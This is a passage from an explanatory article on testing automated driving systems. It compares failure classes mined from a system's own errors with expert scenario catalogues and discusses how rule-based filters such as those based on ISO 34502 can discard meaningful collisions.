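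Studies outside driving show that such changes are common and hard to foresee. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), on image classification, notes that they are most likely when a model has to learn additional classes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that would predict which correct answers a language model would lose in an update, and found none that works in general. In *HiBug2* (2025), fine-tuning an image model to repair one error slice also improved overlapping slices, but made the model slightly worse on slices that did not overlap. If driving systems behave the same way, repairing one failure class can help related classes and harm unrelated ones.

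The closest figures for driving come from CorrectAD, where 10 of the planner's 14 failures after the last round of training remained from the previous round. This suggests that many failures persist through retraining, but the numbers are small and are counts of single scenes. No published driving study seems to have tracked classes of failure across several versions of a system.

Even a correct class should stop tracking failures once engineers have used it to fix most of the failures in it. If training on pedestrians whose legs are hidden cuts the failures in that class from 60 to 5, and total failures fall from 100 to 50, the class's share drops from 60% to 10%. The class remains useful for checking that the old fault hasn't returned, but it no longer shows where the system is weakest.

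Engineers could measure which failure classes survive an update by keeping the class definitions fixed, running the old and new versions on the same new clips and comparing failure rates class by class. They would need to leave a few classes out of the targeted training to separate its effect from the effect of any update. A class that keeps a high failure rate after targeted training probably has a cause that more data won't remove, such as a camera that can't see into low sun. A class that disappears and returns after an unrelated update should stay in the test set permanently.

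### What expert catalogues offer that failures don't

Mining can find a failure only after a system has met the situation, in a recording or in simulation. Hallgarten and colleagues point out that staging a child running into the road to record an emergency stop would be dangerous and unethical. They also note that datasets contain few if any crashed vehicles whose outlines overlap, so a planner trained on them has little chance to learn that these vehicles won't move off. An expert can list both situations without a recording. Experts also overlook situations, such as the pickup towed at a slant, but what they overlook doesn't depend on which roads a fleet has driven.

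Some categories belong in a catalogue because the law requires specific behaviour. A car must stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, whether or not the system has ever failed to. If engineers tested only against known failures, they would have no reason to include school buses while the system handled them correctly, and would miss a fault like the one Waymo's August 2025 release introduced. The law also defines the right behaviour, whereas a mined class often comes from the system disagreeing with a human driver or another model, either of which may be wrong.

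A stable list of scenarios makes it possible to compare systems. If version 1 passes 90% of the tests from its own failure classes and version 2 passes 95% of the tests from a different set, version 2 may be better, or its tests may be easier. The problem is worse between companies, because a developer that searches less thoroughly finds fewer failure classes and has fewer tests to fail. Regulators can compare manufacturers fairly only on scenarios that don't depend on any one manufacturer's search.

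Independence from the developer's data also matters, because the developer decides where the fleet drives, which triggers save a clip, which model labels it and which failures count. An outside assessor can test the vehicle on the scenario classes in a mined catalogue but can't tell which classes are missing. The Volpe types come from police reports, which developers don't control, but those reports describe human drivers' crashes.

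None of these advantages makes an expert category a better predictor of failure. In the invented example, the worst expert category predicted failure no better than a random group of clips, and that would still be true if the law required every test in it.

### Combining the two

Test14-hard suggests a simple way to combine the two approaches, which is to keep the expert types and search for failures within each. Every type stays in the test set, including those that the law or common sense requires, and engineers use the search to choose scenarios within each type. To turn the results into a catalogue, they would still have to describe what the worst scenarios in each type have in common, check the description on new clips, and split the type accordingly. They would also need to repeat the search for each new system, and to use more than one planner in it if they want to rank planners.

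Expert rules can also filter a system's failures before software groups them. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) tested two learned controllers on a simulated two-lane motorway, where a second vehicle learned by trial and error to provoke collisions. They then used rules based on ISO 34502, a standard that lists 24 critical motorway test scenarios, to reject every collision in which that vehicle had left the controller too little room. A further search varied the starting positions, lanes and speeds. Software wrote each remaining collision as a sequence of events, such as "cuts in, brakes in the same lane, collision", and grouped similar sequences, much as Song and colleagues did with crash reports. For each controller, this reduced about 200 distinct failures to about 12 groups.

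The filter removes many cases like the unrealistic vehicles that Hallgarten and colleagues found, but it can also remove failures that matter. With the settings in the study, the gap in metres that a vehicle has to leave when it cuts in is

gap = (v² − u²)/10 + 0.2v + 5

where v is the controller's speed and u the other vehicle's speed, both in m/s. At 30 and 25 m/s this gives 27.5 + 6 + 5, or 38.5 m, enough for the controller to stop even if the other vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² to a standstill. The mild cut-in in the opening section, with the same speeds and a gap of 20 m, requires braking of only 0.7 m/s². If a controller failed to brake and hit the other car, it would have failed an easy test, but the rule would blame the other car and discard the collision. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the rejected collisions in a separate list and checking how hard the controller would have had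 to brake in each.

Selecting scenes by hand within expert types carries a similar risk. For *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, the researchers chose 25 scenes from Val14 in which another vehicle could brake or change lanes dangerously. Most came from two of the 14 types, and the researchers say they can't fully rule out unintentional bias.

Pretschner and colleagues propose clustering recorded drives to check the expert list. The clusters can suggest types missing from the list, and a listed type with no matching cluster can reveal a gap in the data. The comparison could also show that a parameter is missing, such as how wet the road is. Failure classes could be checked the same way. If a class recurs over several versions of one system, or in the systems of several companies, it is not peculiar to one training run, and experts could add it to the shared list. Classes that occur in only one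 version would stay in that developer's own tests.
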